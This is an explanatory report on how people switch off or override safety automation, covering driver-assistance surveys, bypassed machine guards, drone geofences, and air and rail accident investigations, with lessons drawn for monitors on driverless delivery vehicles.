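European rules require cars to have an emergency lane-keeping function, which should act only in critical situations. Many manufacturers add a second function that steers the car towards the middle of its lane in ordinary driving. In *Is technology ruining new cars?*, Passingham reports that in many cars the driver cannot switch off the second function without also switching off the first. Drivers of these cars who turn off the routine steering therefore also lose the protection against drifting into oncoming traffic.

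Insurers have some influence over how often these systems intervene. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicles for British insurers, told Passingham that the most insurable car is often not the one with the fewest false interventions. A manufacturer that sets a system to act early may earn a better assessment, but the assessment will overstate the system's benefit if the owner switches it off.

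The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, commissioned a much larger survey. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) analyses 13,374 responses to an online questionnaire that national clubs distributed, mostly in Germany and Austria. It reports that 30.7% of drivers switch lane keeping off, compared with 12.8% for adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for the vehicle ahead.

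This comparison is biased in favor of cruise control. Drivers turn it on themselves when they want it, so people who dislike it may never need to switch it off, whereas lane keeping is usually on when the car starts. But the drivers also trusted cruise control more, rating it 3.76 out of 5 against 2.80 for lane keeping, so the default setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The most common reason for switching off lane keeping was unpleasant interventions (54.4%), followed by poor reliability (32.8%) and unpleasant warnings (27.9%). Drivers were less satisfied with lane keeping on country roads than on motorways, although MdynamiX expects the greatest safety gains on country roads. Drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated their satisfaction at 3.49, compared with 1.80 for those who felt unfamiliar with it. Familiarity may make drivers more satisfied, but drivers who dislike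 a system also have little reason to get to know it.

### Why the figures differ

| Survey | Who answered | What the figures count | Speed assistance | Lane keeping | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVR | 507 truck drivers | Switching off regularly, in DVR's description | 16% | 56% | 5% |
| Which? | About 1,560 British car owners | Switching off at least some of the time | 46% | 42% | 34% |
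| MdynamiX | 13,374 drivers reached through motoring clubs | Actively switching off | Not covered | 30.7% | Not covered |

The wording of the question alone can produce large differences. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 25 always switch lane keeping off and another 20 do so on one trip in thirty. A survey of who switches it off at least some of the time will report 45%, while a survey of who does so regularly may report 25%. Together, the drivers make about 26% of their trips without it. This share of trips matters most for safety, but none of the three surveys measured it.

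The samples differ as well. Which? weighted its answers to represent the population, while the FIA's respondents were mostly frequent drivers with an interest in technology. In Denmark, where drivers were the most satisfied, almost 95% of respondents were men, and men in every country rated the systems somewhat higher than women did. Lorry drivers spend far longer at the wheel than most car owners and drive a vehicle that fills most of its lane, so lane keeping can annoy them more often. Many older lorries lack ISA, so if DVR's 16% is a share of all drivers, the share among those who have ISA is higher.

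The gap for emergency braking, 5% against 34%, is harder to explain. The looser wording in the British survey must account for part of it, and some car owners may have been thinking of collision warnings or automatic braking during parking. The British figure is not good evidence that a third of cars are on the road without emergency braking.

Complaints vary just as much. Autotrade.ie's *Survey reveals majority of drivers recognise life-saving benefits of ADAS* reports that 23% of surveyed drivers called some features distracting, irritating or intrusive, less than half the share among the German council's truck drivers. More than half of the drivers in the Autotrade.ie article said the systems had prevented a collision, though a driver can seldom know what would have happened without the intervention.

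### How often speed assistance is wrong

Drivers might switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA) because it often gets the speed limit wrong, or because it gets the limit right and they want to go faster. A more accurate system would help with the first problem but do little about the second. In 2026, Thatcham tested ISA's accuracy by driving three cars just over 4,500 miles on British roads.

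Thatcham's main criticism is that the European approval test measures accuracy by distance. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that the 90% threshold applies to a drive of about 250 miles. Thatcham also counted how often the car showed the right limit after the limit changed, ignoring delays of up to two seconds. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for both measures.

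| Car | Correct share of distance | Correct share of speed-limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because a single correct reading counts for many kilometres when the limit stays the same over a long stretch. Suppose the limit changes every 3 km, the car gets one change in four wrong, and each error lasts 1 km. The car is then right for about 92% of the distance and passes the test, but the driver encounters an error every 12 km, or five an hour at an average of 60 km/h.

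All three cars displayed speed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 100 mph. If ISA passes such a reading to the cruise control, the car may accelerate or brake sharply. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter out any reading that is not a recognised limit in the country concerned. The filter would remove a 100 mph reading but not a 50 mph reading in a 30 mph zone.

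Al-Ani told Auto Express that such errors are why people switch speed assistance off. Thatcham's tests cannot establish this because they measured cars, not owners' behaviour. In the Which? survey, most people who disabled speed assistance gave a different reason, saying they did not need it. Even a system that made no errors would warn a driver who habitually does 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. MdynamiX found no correlation between a car's age and its driver's satisfaction with lane keeping or cruise control, although newer systems are presumably better. It attributes this to expectations rising along with performance.

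False alarms therefore probably account for much of the switching off, but nobody yet knows what share. If errors are the main cause, MG owners should switch ISA off far more often than BMW owners, after allowing for differences in who buys each car. The usage figures that manufacturers had to report to European authorities from 2024 could supply these rates if someone separated them by model.

Drivers' irritation is also a poor guide to which errors are dangerous. *On-road driving*, from the European safety-rating organisation Euro NCAP, notes that a speed-limit reading below the true limit frustrates drivers, while one above it can endanger them. Drivers will notice and complain about a warning at a legal speed, but they hear nothing when the car wrongly shows 50 in a 30 zone. If a driverless delivery vehicle obeyed a reading that was too low, it would hold up traffic and soon prompt a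 call to the parcel company. A reading that was too high would make deliveries faster, and the company might not look for the cause.

Euro NCAP has started to test both kinds of accuracy. Its draft protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), awards separate points for being right over more than 80% of the distance and at more than 80% of changes. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would miss the second threshold. Al-Ani would raise that threshold to 90%, which only the BMW would meet. But Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, so a car that scores badly can still be sold if its system meets the legal test.

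### Bypassed machine guards

Factory workers have been switching off protection for much longer than drivers have, and at greater risk to their hands. A guard keeps people away from moving parts, or stops the machine when someone opens a door or reaches in. In 2006 HVBG, then the association of German accident insurers for industry, published the first large study of how often people bypass such guards and why. The study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), used one questionnaire for general estimates and a second for about 200 individual machines.

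The 940 people who answered the general questionnaire estimated that 37% of guards on metalworking machines were bypassed. Apfeld (2011) divides this into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are informed guesses rather than counts. About two-thirds of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the specialists employed by companies estimated that just under a third of guards were bypassed. The researchers considered inspecting every firm but judged the effort unjustifiable because there were some 133,000 metalworking firms. The second questionnaire cannot give a rate either, because inspectors filled it in only where they had found a bypassed guard or someone had pointed one out.

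Saving time was the main incentive. According to the full German report, published by the insurers' current association, DGUV, 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Respondents also believed that about a third of firms tolerated the practice.

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) points out that people bypassed guards on newer machines too, so old equipment was not the main problem. They often did so because the manufacturer had provided no safe way to set the machine up or trace a fault. A fitter looking for the cause of a jam may need to watch the parts move, which is impossible if opening the guard stops all movement. A special mode that allows slow movement while the guard is open would remove the reason to bypass it. Such a mode is a conditional exemption that ends when the fitter closes the guard, whereas a bypass lasts until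 somebody undoes it.

A later survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, suggests some improvement. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people, most of them safety specialists, estimated that guards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. More than half thought bypassing had declined over ten years, and 18.5% thought it had grown. The two estimates are not directly comparable, since the first covers guards in metalworking and the second machines in many industries. For wood and metal firms alone, the later figure was 29.6%. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which would attract people already interested in the subject.

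Fault-finding was again the most common occasion for bypassing, named by 63.3% of respondents, ahead of setting up and repairs. Half of the respondents could recall a case that a supervisor had known about. In firms where supervisors had tolerated bypassing at least once, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% in other firms. Bypassing had led to an accident in 36.8% of the firms that tolerated it, compared with 17.9% of the others. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but respondents who know a firm well are also more likely to have heard about both. More than a fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff bypass a guard, mostly while installing or testing a machine.

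These findings probably carry over to AI-controlled machines better than the surveys of motorists do, because the same employer owns the machine, sets the pace and supervises the person at the controls. If the delivery vehicle's runtime monitor halts it for every blowing plastic bag, a technician under pressure to clear the morning's parcels has the same motive as the fitter to disable the monitor, and a depot manager has a motive not to ask about it. If only the parcel company can read the log, nobody with an interest in stopping this would learn of it from the log. The provider or the licensing authority should receive a notice whenever someone disables the monitor, and many notices from one depot would be a reason to examine the monitor as well as the staff.

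### DJI's geofences

For about a decade, DJI, the largest drone maker, blocked its drones from flying in certain places, such as close to major airports, unless it unlocked the area for the pilot. In January 2025 it replaced these enforced geofences in the United States with warnings, as it had already done in much of Europe. A pilot who approaches a restricted area now sees an alert and can dismiss it and fly on without DJI's approval.

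DJI argued that American law makes the pilot responsible for a flight and does not require manufacturers to fit geofences. Most drones must now also broadcast their identity and position, which gives the authorities another way to find offenders. Under the old system, a fire crew or surveyor with official permission to fly still had to ask a private company to unlock the drone, and could lose time waiting.

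Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected to the change, saying that automatic geofencing had contributed a good deal to aviation safety, especially by restraining pilots who know little about airspace. The timing also drew criticism because a drone had struck a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles only days earlier, though the change could not have caused that collision.

The objection is strongest for pilots who dismiss alerts without reading them. A warning should be enough for someone who didn't know about the airport, but it won't stop a pilot who wants the footage anyway. In the British crash estimates, a speed warning was likewise far less effective than a limiter. DJI's complaint about delays, however, is about who controlled the unlock. The aviation authority could have issued it with the flight permission, which would have spared the fire crew the wait and kept the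 hard limit for everyone else.

Incident data do not settle whether the change led more DJI drones to enter the formerly closed areas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, and it counted more in early 2025 than in early 2024. But witnesses can rarely identify a drone's make, and some of the objects they report are not drones. A wave of alleged sightings over New Jersey in late 2024 had also made people more likely to look up and report what they saw. A better test would use the identity signals that drones broadcast to compare how often DJI's drones and other makers' drones entered those areas before and after the change.

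## Accident investigations: limits that were wrong and limits that were switched off

Surveys can show how often people switch a limit off, but they seldom show what happened in the minutes afterwards. Accident investigators can often reconstruct those minutes second by second, because aircraft and trains carry data recorders. The automation in the following cases used fixed rules and did not learn, so the findings apply only partly to AI. They are most useful for showing what a crew needs, besides permission, to end an intervention that has gone wrong.

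### Hard and soft limits in the air

Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within safe angles and speeds. The most important angle is the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. Raising it increases lift up to a critical point, beyond which the wing stalls and the aircraft drops.

Airbus makes the angle-of-attack limit hard, while Boeing makes it soft. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, gives Airbus's account of how its limit works. Once the angle of attack reaches a threshold that Airbus calls AlphaProt, the position of the pilot's sidestick sets the angle. Pulling the stick all the way back raises the angle only slightly, to a maximum called AlphaMax. If the pilot lets go, the computers lower the nose until the measured angle returns to AlphaProt.

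Airbus guards mainly against pilot error. It reasons that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get nearly all the lift the wing can give, without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling. Boeing is more concerned with design error, and reasons that the pilot should have the last word because designers cannot foresee every emergency.

An Airbus crew can still remove the hard limit, but only indirectly. All the protections work in "Normal Law", the normal mode. If enough of the equipment they depend on stops working, the aircraft changes to "Alternate Law", which keeps some of them, or "Direct Law", which keeps none. A crew can force this change by switching off equipment that supplies data to the computers, though few pilots would think of doing so as an override.

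### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard took off from Bilbao at 07:48. About eight minutes later, in air at −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position, both reading about 4.5 degrees. The flight computers compare the three readings and reject any that differs too much from the average. Because the two frozen sensors agreed with each other, the computers kept using them and eventually rejected the one that worked.

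Nothing happened at first, because 4.5 degrees was below the threshold. But AlphaProt falls as an aircraft gains speed, and by 08:03 it was down to 4.2 degrees. While the autopilot is on, the protection activates only when the reading is a full degree above AlphaProt. The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and did what pilots usually do when automation behaves strangely, which is to take manual control. He or she switched the autopilot off at 08:03:52, and this immediately triggered the protection.

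The computers lowered the nose to reduce the measured angle, but the reading was frozen, so they kept commanding the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, yet the nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after switching off the autopilot, he said the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. By 08:05:20 the aircraft was level at about 27,000 feet, nearly 4,000 feet lower than a minute and a half earlier.

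Pulling back on the stick probably worked because it could still demand an angle as high as the frozen reading. AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees when the descent began, but it also falls as speed increases. Had it dropped below the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, even a full pull would have demanded a smaller angle than that reading. European regulators confirmed this danger in a directive quoted in AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014), which says that in the worst case the pilot cannot stop the nose-down movement even with the stick fully back.

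The captain then had to hold the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour. The crew's handbook had no procedure for the problem, and resetting two of the flight computers changed nothing. The aircraft had automatically sent the three sensor readings to the airline's technicians at 08:11, and the crew wrote to them at 08:24. The technicians first suggested switching off data unit 3, the one with the working sensor, if necessary. The crew switched it off at 08:36 and then back on. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and at 08:57 that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew did so at 08:59. The aircraft changed to Alternate Law, the protection ended, and the captain could let go of the stick. They landed safely at 09:49.

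The crew could reach the switches the whole time, but it took 55 minutes for anyone to work out which one to use. The delay was survivable because the aircraft was high. An aircraft descending at 4,000 feet a minute takes almost seven minutes to reach sea level from 27,000 feet, but only 75 seconds from 5,000 feet.

Airbus sent operators a procedure on 8 December. The European regulator made it compulsory the next day in an emergency directive, which took effect on 11 December (EASA, 2014). Airlines had to brief crews before their next flight. If the nose drops in this way, pilots must leave one data unit on and switch off the other two. This disables the faulty protection but also disables others, and AIN notes that a risk of false stall warnings remains.

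Regulators already knew that these sensors could jam. The FAA (2012) had issued an emergency directive for the A320 family after a blockage on an Airbus A330. Jammed sensors can also keep a protection from acting when it should. In 2008, an A320 crew near Perpignan, France, flew low-speed checks close to the sea without knowing that ice had blocked the sensors. They lost control and all seven people aboard died, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts.

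Comparing several sensors protects against a fault only if the sensors fail independently. If low sun dazzles two cameras on a delivery vehicle, software that goes by the majority reading may reject the radar that still detects a pedestrian. The remote operator should therefore see any disagreement between the sensors as well as the software's conclusion.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handles. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack is high. The original version relied on a single sensor.

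Pilots could override MCAS with a thumb switch on the control column, which moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after they released the switch. They could also disable the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches between the seats, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. The cut-out switches were part of the checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", a fault that pilots knew from older 737s.

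The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, describes a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. Just after take-off, a faulty sensor set off a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain compared the displays, concluded that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS, an automated flight-control system, had lowered the nose three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

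The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser and used the cut-out switches to turn off its motor, a little over two minutes after he radioed that the flight was in difficulty. When he turned the motor back on a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so he turned the motor off again and continued to Jakarta.

In the maintenance log he noted that the speed and altitude displays disagreed and that a pressure warning light had come on, but he did not mention the shaking column or the cut-out switches. He wrote in a safety report that a trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed with a new crew.

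MCAS works only when the wing flaps are retracted. On the second flight, Lion Air 610, it first lowered the nose about nine minutes before the crash, as the flaps came up. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive until they retracted them a second time. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of that second retraction, and the pilots had no reason to connect the flaps with their problem. From then on, MCAS moved the stabiliser about 25 times in six and a half minutes.

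The captain countered nearly every stabiliser movement with his thumb switch, often holding it for six seconds or more, and kept the aircraft at roughly 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer was reading aloud the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken over a minute to find and was the wrong one for the stabiliser problem.

The captain then asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's timeline does not record the captain explaining how much trim he had needed to hold the nose up. The first officer pressed the trim switch for shorter periods than the captain had, mostly one or two seconds, and the stabiliser moved steadily towards full nose-down. Near the end he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force. The recording stops one minute after he said he had control. All 189 people aboard died.

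Any pilot could disable MCAS with switches that worked, but the flight manual and training did not mention the system, according to a statement by the head of KNKT in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing had assumed a crew would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds and had never tested repeated activation in a simulator. The investigators found such assumptions about pilots consistent with industry guidelines, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, so the mistake was not Boeing's alone.

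The earlier crew succeeded without knowing about MCAS, but they had a third pilot watching, and the captain had handed over the flying before he tried to diagnose the fault. Airlines normally fly the 737 with two pilots, and a safety control that works with three people in the cockpit may fail with two. The earlier crew's success therefore does not show that pilots could do without the information.

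The second accident shows that information is not always enough either. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American regulator told airlines how to recognise the fault and use the cut-out switches. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the left angle-of-attack sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed immediately after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

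Ethiopia's investigators reported that this crew did use the switches. The aircraft was flying very fast, partly because its engines remained near take-off power, and the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They apparently switched the motor back on to help turn the wheel, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The flight lasted about six minutes. All 157 people aboard died, and the aircraft was grounded worldwide within days, according to The Independent.

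Boeing's later changes reduced what the crew must do in those minutes. The revised software compares readings from two sensors and lowers the nose only once each time the angle becomes too high. Pilots can overcome it by pulling on the column. For an AI-controlled machine, too, it is safer to limit the strength and number of automatic interventions than to rely on someone finding the off switch. The delivery vehicle's monitor might brake once for an obstacle that only one sensor detects, then hold the vehicle still and request instructions from the operator, instead of braking repeatedly in moving traffic.

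### Wootton Bassett

At Wootton Bassett, a junction on the main line west of London, the crew had disabled protection that was working. On 7 March 2015, Tangmere, a steam locomotive built in 1947, was hauling 13 coaches from Bristol towards Southend for the charter operator West Coast Railways. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), by the British rail accident investigators, RAIB, explains the two safety systems on board.

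The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn before a speed restriction or a signal that is not green. If the driver does not press a button within 2.7 seconds, AWS applies the brakes. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. On the locomotive Tangmere, both systems acted through the same brake valve.

The horn sounded for a temporary speed restriction of 85 mph. The train was doing 59 mph and its maximum was 75 mph, so the driver did not need to slow down. He had his head out of the side window because steam and smoke obscured the windscreen. He pressed the button after 4.1 seconds, and the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop the train and call the signaller, but restarting a steam train takes time and would probably have delayed other trains. He signalled to the fireman, who opened a valve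 near the cab floor. About 12 seconds after the braking began, it no longer had any effect.

The train passed a yellow caution signal a second and a half later. The horn had sounded for this signal too, and the driver had pressed the button within half a second, thinking it was still the warning about the speed restriction. He was busy with the brakes and did not see the signal. The train then crossed a TPWS sensor at 53 mph, 8 mph above its trigger speed. TPWS commanded the brakes, but the open valve blocked the command. Neither man had fully understood that the valve also affected TPWS, and the lights and horn did not indicate this, because both systems otherwise appeared to work normally.

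The driver saw the red signal too late, and RAIB found that the train stopped 550 metres past it, across the junction. Another passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before he passed the signal. Nobody was hurt. RAIB calculated that with working TPWS brakes, the train would still have overrun by about 420 metres but would have stopped clear of the line the other train had used.

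It makes sense for a train to brake automatically after its driver misses a warning, because a driver who misses one may miss the next, as this driver did. He could reasonably think the speed restriction was irrelevant to his train, but that gave him no reason to think it was safe to continue without automatic brakes.

The valve had legitimate uses, for example when another locomotive was towing Tangmere. A driver in service was allowed to isolate AWS only if it was defective or the track made it unusable, and only after stopping and speaking to the signaller. Industry standards also forbade placing the isolating device where the driver could operate it from the driving position. On Tangmere the driver would have had to leave that position, but the fireman could reach the valve in seconds. The engineer who approved the layout had noted that steam locomotives normally carried an inspector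 and that a wire seal would secure the valve. By 2015 West Coast Railways no longer sent inspectors on every trip. Staff did not record the numbers on the seals, and most crew members who spoke to RAIB had never seen a seal on the valve.

Opening the valve had almost certainly become accepted practice among some of Tangmere's crews. Witnesses' estimates of how often it happened ranged from nearly every journey to two or three times in several years. The recorder channel that should have logged the valve had not worked for almost 11 months, but RAIB could tell from other channels that crews had bypassed the brakes on two of the three earlier days for which it had data. Crews also had a legitimate complaint about the electronic horn, which was only a few decibels louder than the noise in the cab, so drivers missed warnings and triggered braking they considered needless. Moving the horn closer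 to the driver in 2013 had not solved the problem.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the British rail regulator, prosecuted West Coast Railways and the driver, and both pleaded guilty. ORR's *Train operator fined for safety failings* (2016) reports that the court fined the company £200,000 plus £64,000 in costs and gave the driver a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months. SHP's *200k fine following west coast steam train near miss* adds that he had to do 80 hours of unpaid work.

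Restrictions on the company's trains may have cost it more than the fine. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, suspended the company from them for five weeks in spring 2015. That October, near Doncaster, another of its firemen switched a control unit off and on to cancel a TPWS brake application while the driver had his back turned and was talking to the signaller. ORR then banned the company's steam trains until the company could prevent such interference, and in February 2016 ORR stopped all of its main-line trains for more than five weeks. The second bypass came after the first suspension, so punishing the company had not been enough to change every crew member's behaviour.

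### The cases compared

| Case | Who understood the problem | Who could act | Time taken | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 1829 | Technicians on the ground, after 48 minutes | The crew, by switching off data units | 55 minutes to end the intervention | Flight recorder; messages to and from the ground |
| Lion Air, 28 October | The captain recognised a stabiliser fault, but not its cause | The crew, with cut-out switches | A little over two minutes after the urgency call | Flight recorder; log entry that omitted the switches |
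| Lion Air 610 | Nobody aboard | The crew, with the same switches | Never disabled; about nine minutes to the crash | Flight and voice recorders |
| Ethiopian 302 | The crew, at least in part | The crew, but the manual wheel was too heavy to turn | About six minutes from take-off to the crash | Flight and voice recorders |
| Wootton Bassett | No fault in the protection; the crew misjudged what they were disabling | The fireman, at the driver's signal | 12 seconds to defeat the brakes | Partial train recorder; no usable record of seals |

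A fireman disabled a train's working brake protection in seconds with one valve, while two airline pilots with a combined 23,000 flying hours needed help from the ground to end a faulty intervention. Making every limit easier to switch off would have helped the pilots but made the railway crew's mistake even easier. A better remedy for both is a control that affects a single function and shows the user what it will disable. TPWS would have braked the train if the valve had cut out only the warning system. With a marked switch for the angle-of-attack protection, the Airbus crew could have tried turning it off in the first minutes and kept the other protections.

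In the Lufthansa case, the sensor readings reached the ground at 08:11, but the crew, who had the switches, did not receive the correct diagnosis until 08:52. A driverless fleet would have the same division between the provider's engineers and the remote operator, who would rarely have 41 minutes to act in traffic. The operator needs a simple action that is safe before anyone has a diagnosis, such as stopping the vehicle clear of traffic. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent action, so the crew had to find the right switch.

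Legal authority made little difference in any of the cases. The pilots were already allowed to depart from the rules in an emergency, and the railway crew broke a rule they had been tested on.

The records were weakest where they depended on the person who had used the override. Lion Air's captain did not log his use of the cut-out switches, and the next crew took over an aircraft with the same fault. The flight recorder had captured the use of the switches, and if the aircraft had also reported it automatically to the maintenance staff, they would have had a strong reason to ground the aircraft. Similarly, when someone has had to disable a protection during one of the delivery vehicle's trips, the vehicle should not start another until a qualified person has found out why.

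### Overrides that ended well

KNKT warns that its reports may mislead if used for anything other than improving safety. They are a particularly risky guide to who should hold an override, because investigators mostly study flights and journeys that went wrong. The Lion Air crew's success on 28 October is known in such detail only because the aircraft crashed the next morning. Without the crash, the episode might have remained a safety report in the airline's files.

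Cases in which a limit prevented harm are just as hard to find. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes a rare exception. In July 2012, an Air France A321 lost speed on the approach to Paris without the crew noticing, until the same type of protection that misfired on the Lufthansa flight activated. Nothing was damaged. Automatic ground-collision avoidance is another exception, because the air force counted the pilots it saved.

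Suppose, as a made-up example, that a protection wrongly pushes the nose down five times in ten million flights and prevents 200 stalls, or 40 for each fault. If investigators report all five faults but only ten of the prevented stalls, a reader of the reports will think the protection prevents only two stalls for each fault. Missing reports of successful overrides have the opposite effect, because they make the power to override look less useful than it is. Nobody can tell from accident reports alone which distortion is larger.

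RAIB cites industry figures that British trains passed more than 500 red signals a year in the late 1990s and fewer than 300 in 2014/15. The fall is attributed to TPWS together with better driving and procedures, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the automatic brake. They still suggest how much a bypass puts at risk, as does the 1997 Southall crash, which killed seven people on a train running with AWS isolated.

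Routine recorder data come closer to filling the gap because they include journeys that no accident investigator would examine. BFU obtained airlines' analyses of how often angle-of-attack sensors had stuck on ordinary flights, but the airlines had used different methods, and BFU had not yet derived a probability from them. After Wootton Bassett, West Coast Railways began analysing at least one recording a year for each driver. The first batches revealed late responses to warnings, and managers confirmed from the control room's logs that the drivers had reported the braking that followed.

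## Incidents in which people on the scene could not stop the machine

The pilots and railway staff in those accidents had trained on their equipment and could reach its switches. Passengers, passers-by and police officers often have only a red button, an alarm handle or a telephone number, and most of them have never used it. In the incidents below, the control usually worked, but people overlooked it, got no answer when they used it, or needed the machine to do something other than stop.

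### The escalator at Davis station

An escalator's stop button is easy to use, but nobody pressed one in time to save Steven McCluskey, 40, at Davis station near Boston. He fell at the bottom of a moving escalator shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. About a dozen people walked past before one called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

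Indifference only partly explains why riders did not press the button beside them. Perez notes that two of them pulled briefly at McCluskey before moving on, so they were willing to help. He also cites a study of camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Some riders may not have noticed the button, or may have assumed that only staff could press it.

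The operator, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), responded with an announcement on station screens that showed riders where the red buttons are and advised them to press one and call 911 in an emergency, according to Particle's *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and she hurt her hand. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider just ahead of her pressed the button and the steps stopped within about two minutes of the accident. The MBTA praised the rider and repeated that any member of the public may stop an escalator, according to Elevator World (2026).

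The campaign may have helped, but the two accidents also differed in other ways. The second victim fell right behind another rider, whereas McCluskey was already on the ground when people passed him before dawn. News coverage of his death would also have taught many Boston riders about the button. In June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had caught someone's loose clothing, and firefighters freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). These two quick stops came after the publicity began, but there is no figure for how often riders pressed the buttons before then.

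Attentive staff can be just as fast. At a Washington metro station, a rider with a pushcart fell backwards near the bottom of an escalator, and the station manager shut it down about 57 seconds later, according to *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) by WMSC, the commission that oversees the metro's safety. At Davis, the first employee took more than twenty minutes. A public button is most valuable when no employee is watching, but those are also the hours with the fewest bystanders.

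### The alarm on the London Underground

Stopping an underground train can endanger passengers, so the alarm handle does less than the escalator button. If any part of the train is at a platform, pulling the handle applies the emergency brake. Between stations it only alerts the driver, and the train carries on to the next platform. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) explains that staff can best deal with an emergency in a station. In the tunnel, passengers who left the train could touch rails carrying 630 volts, which is also why these trains have no emergency door release. According to Perez, the British law of 1868 likewise required a way for passengers to reach the crew, not a way to stop the train.

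The rule works poorly when a train is leaving. If someone pulls the handle in the first few seconds, the train stops partly in the tunnel with its doors locked.

On 25 August 2013, an electrical fault in a motor sent smoke into a crowded train at Holland Park. The train had moved about five metres when the first passenger alarm stopped it. Passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes. The driver could talk to only one car at a time, and each new alarm sounded at full volume until he acknowledged it. When he asked what was wrong, passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they meant a fight. He went to look and left his handheld radio behind. Controllers saw on camera that people were climbing out, but for two minutes they had no way to tell him.

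At Holland Park, about 13 people, including children, climbed through the gaps between the cars to reach the platform. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the train had stopped. Nobody reported an injury, and RAIB found that the passengers had been at virtually no risk from fire. Climbing out was more dangerous than staying on the train, because anyone who slipped could have fallen onto the track. Smoke alone does not explain the panic, because passengers reportedly stayed calm that November when an electrical fault produced heavier smoke at South Kensington station. The Holland Park passengers were also behind locked doors, could see no staff and heard no announcement.

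RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes a similar failure ten years later. On 5 May 2023 a train left the station with smoke coming from beneath one car, probably from dirt heating up on its braking equipment. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel. The driver could not open the doors at the platform without also opening those in the tunnel. The controller was busy with another incident and did not answer the driver's call. The driver thought the smell was a routine nuisance and made no announcement for about four and a half minutes.

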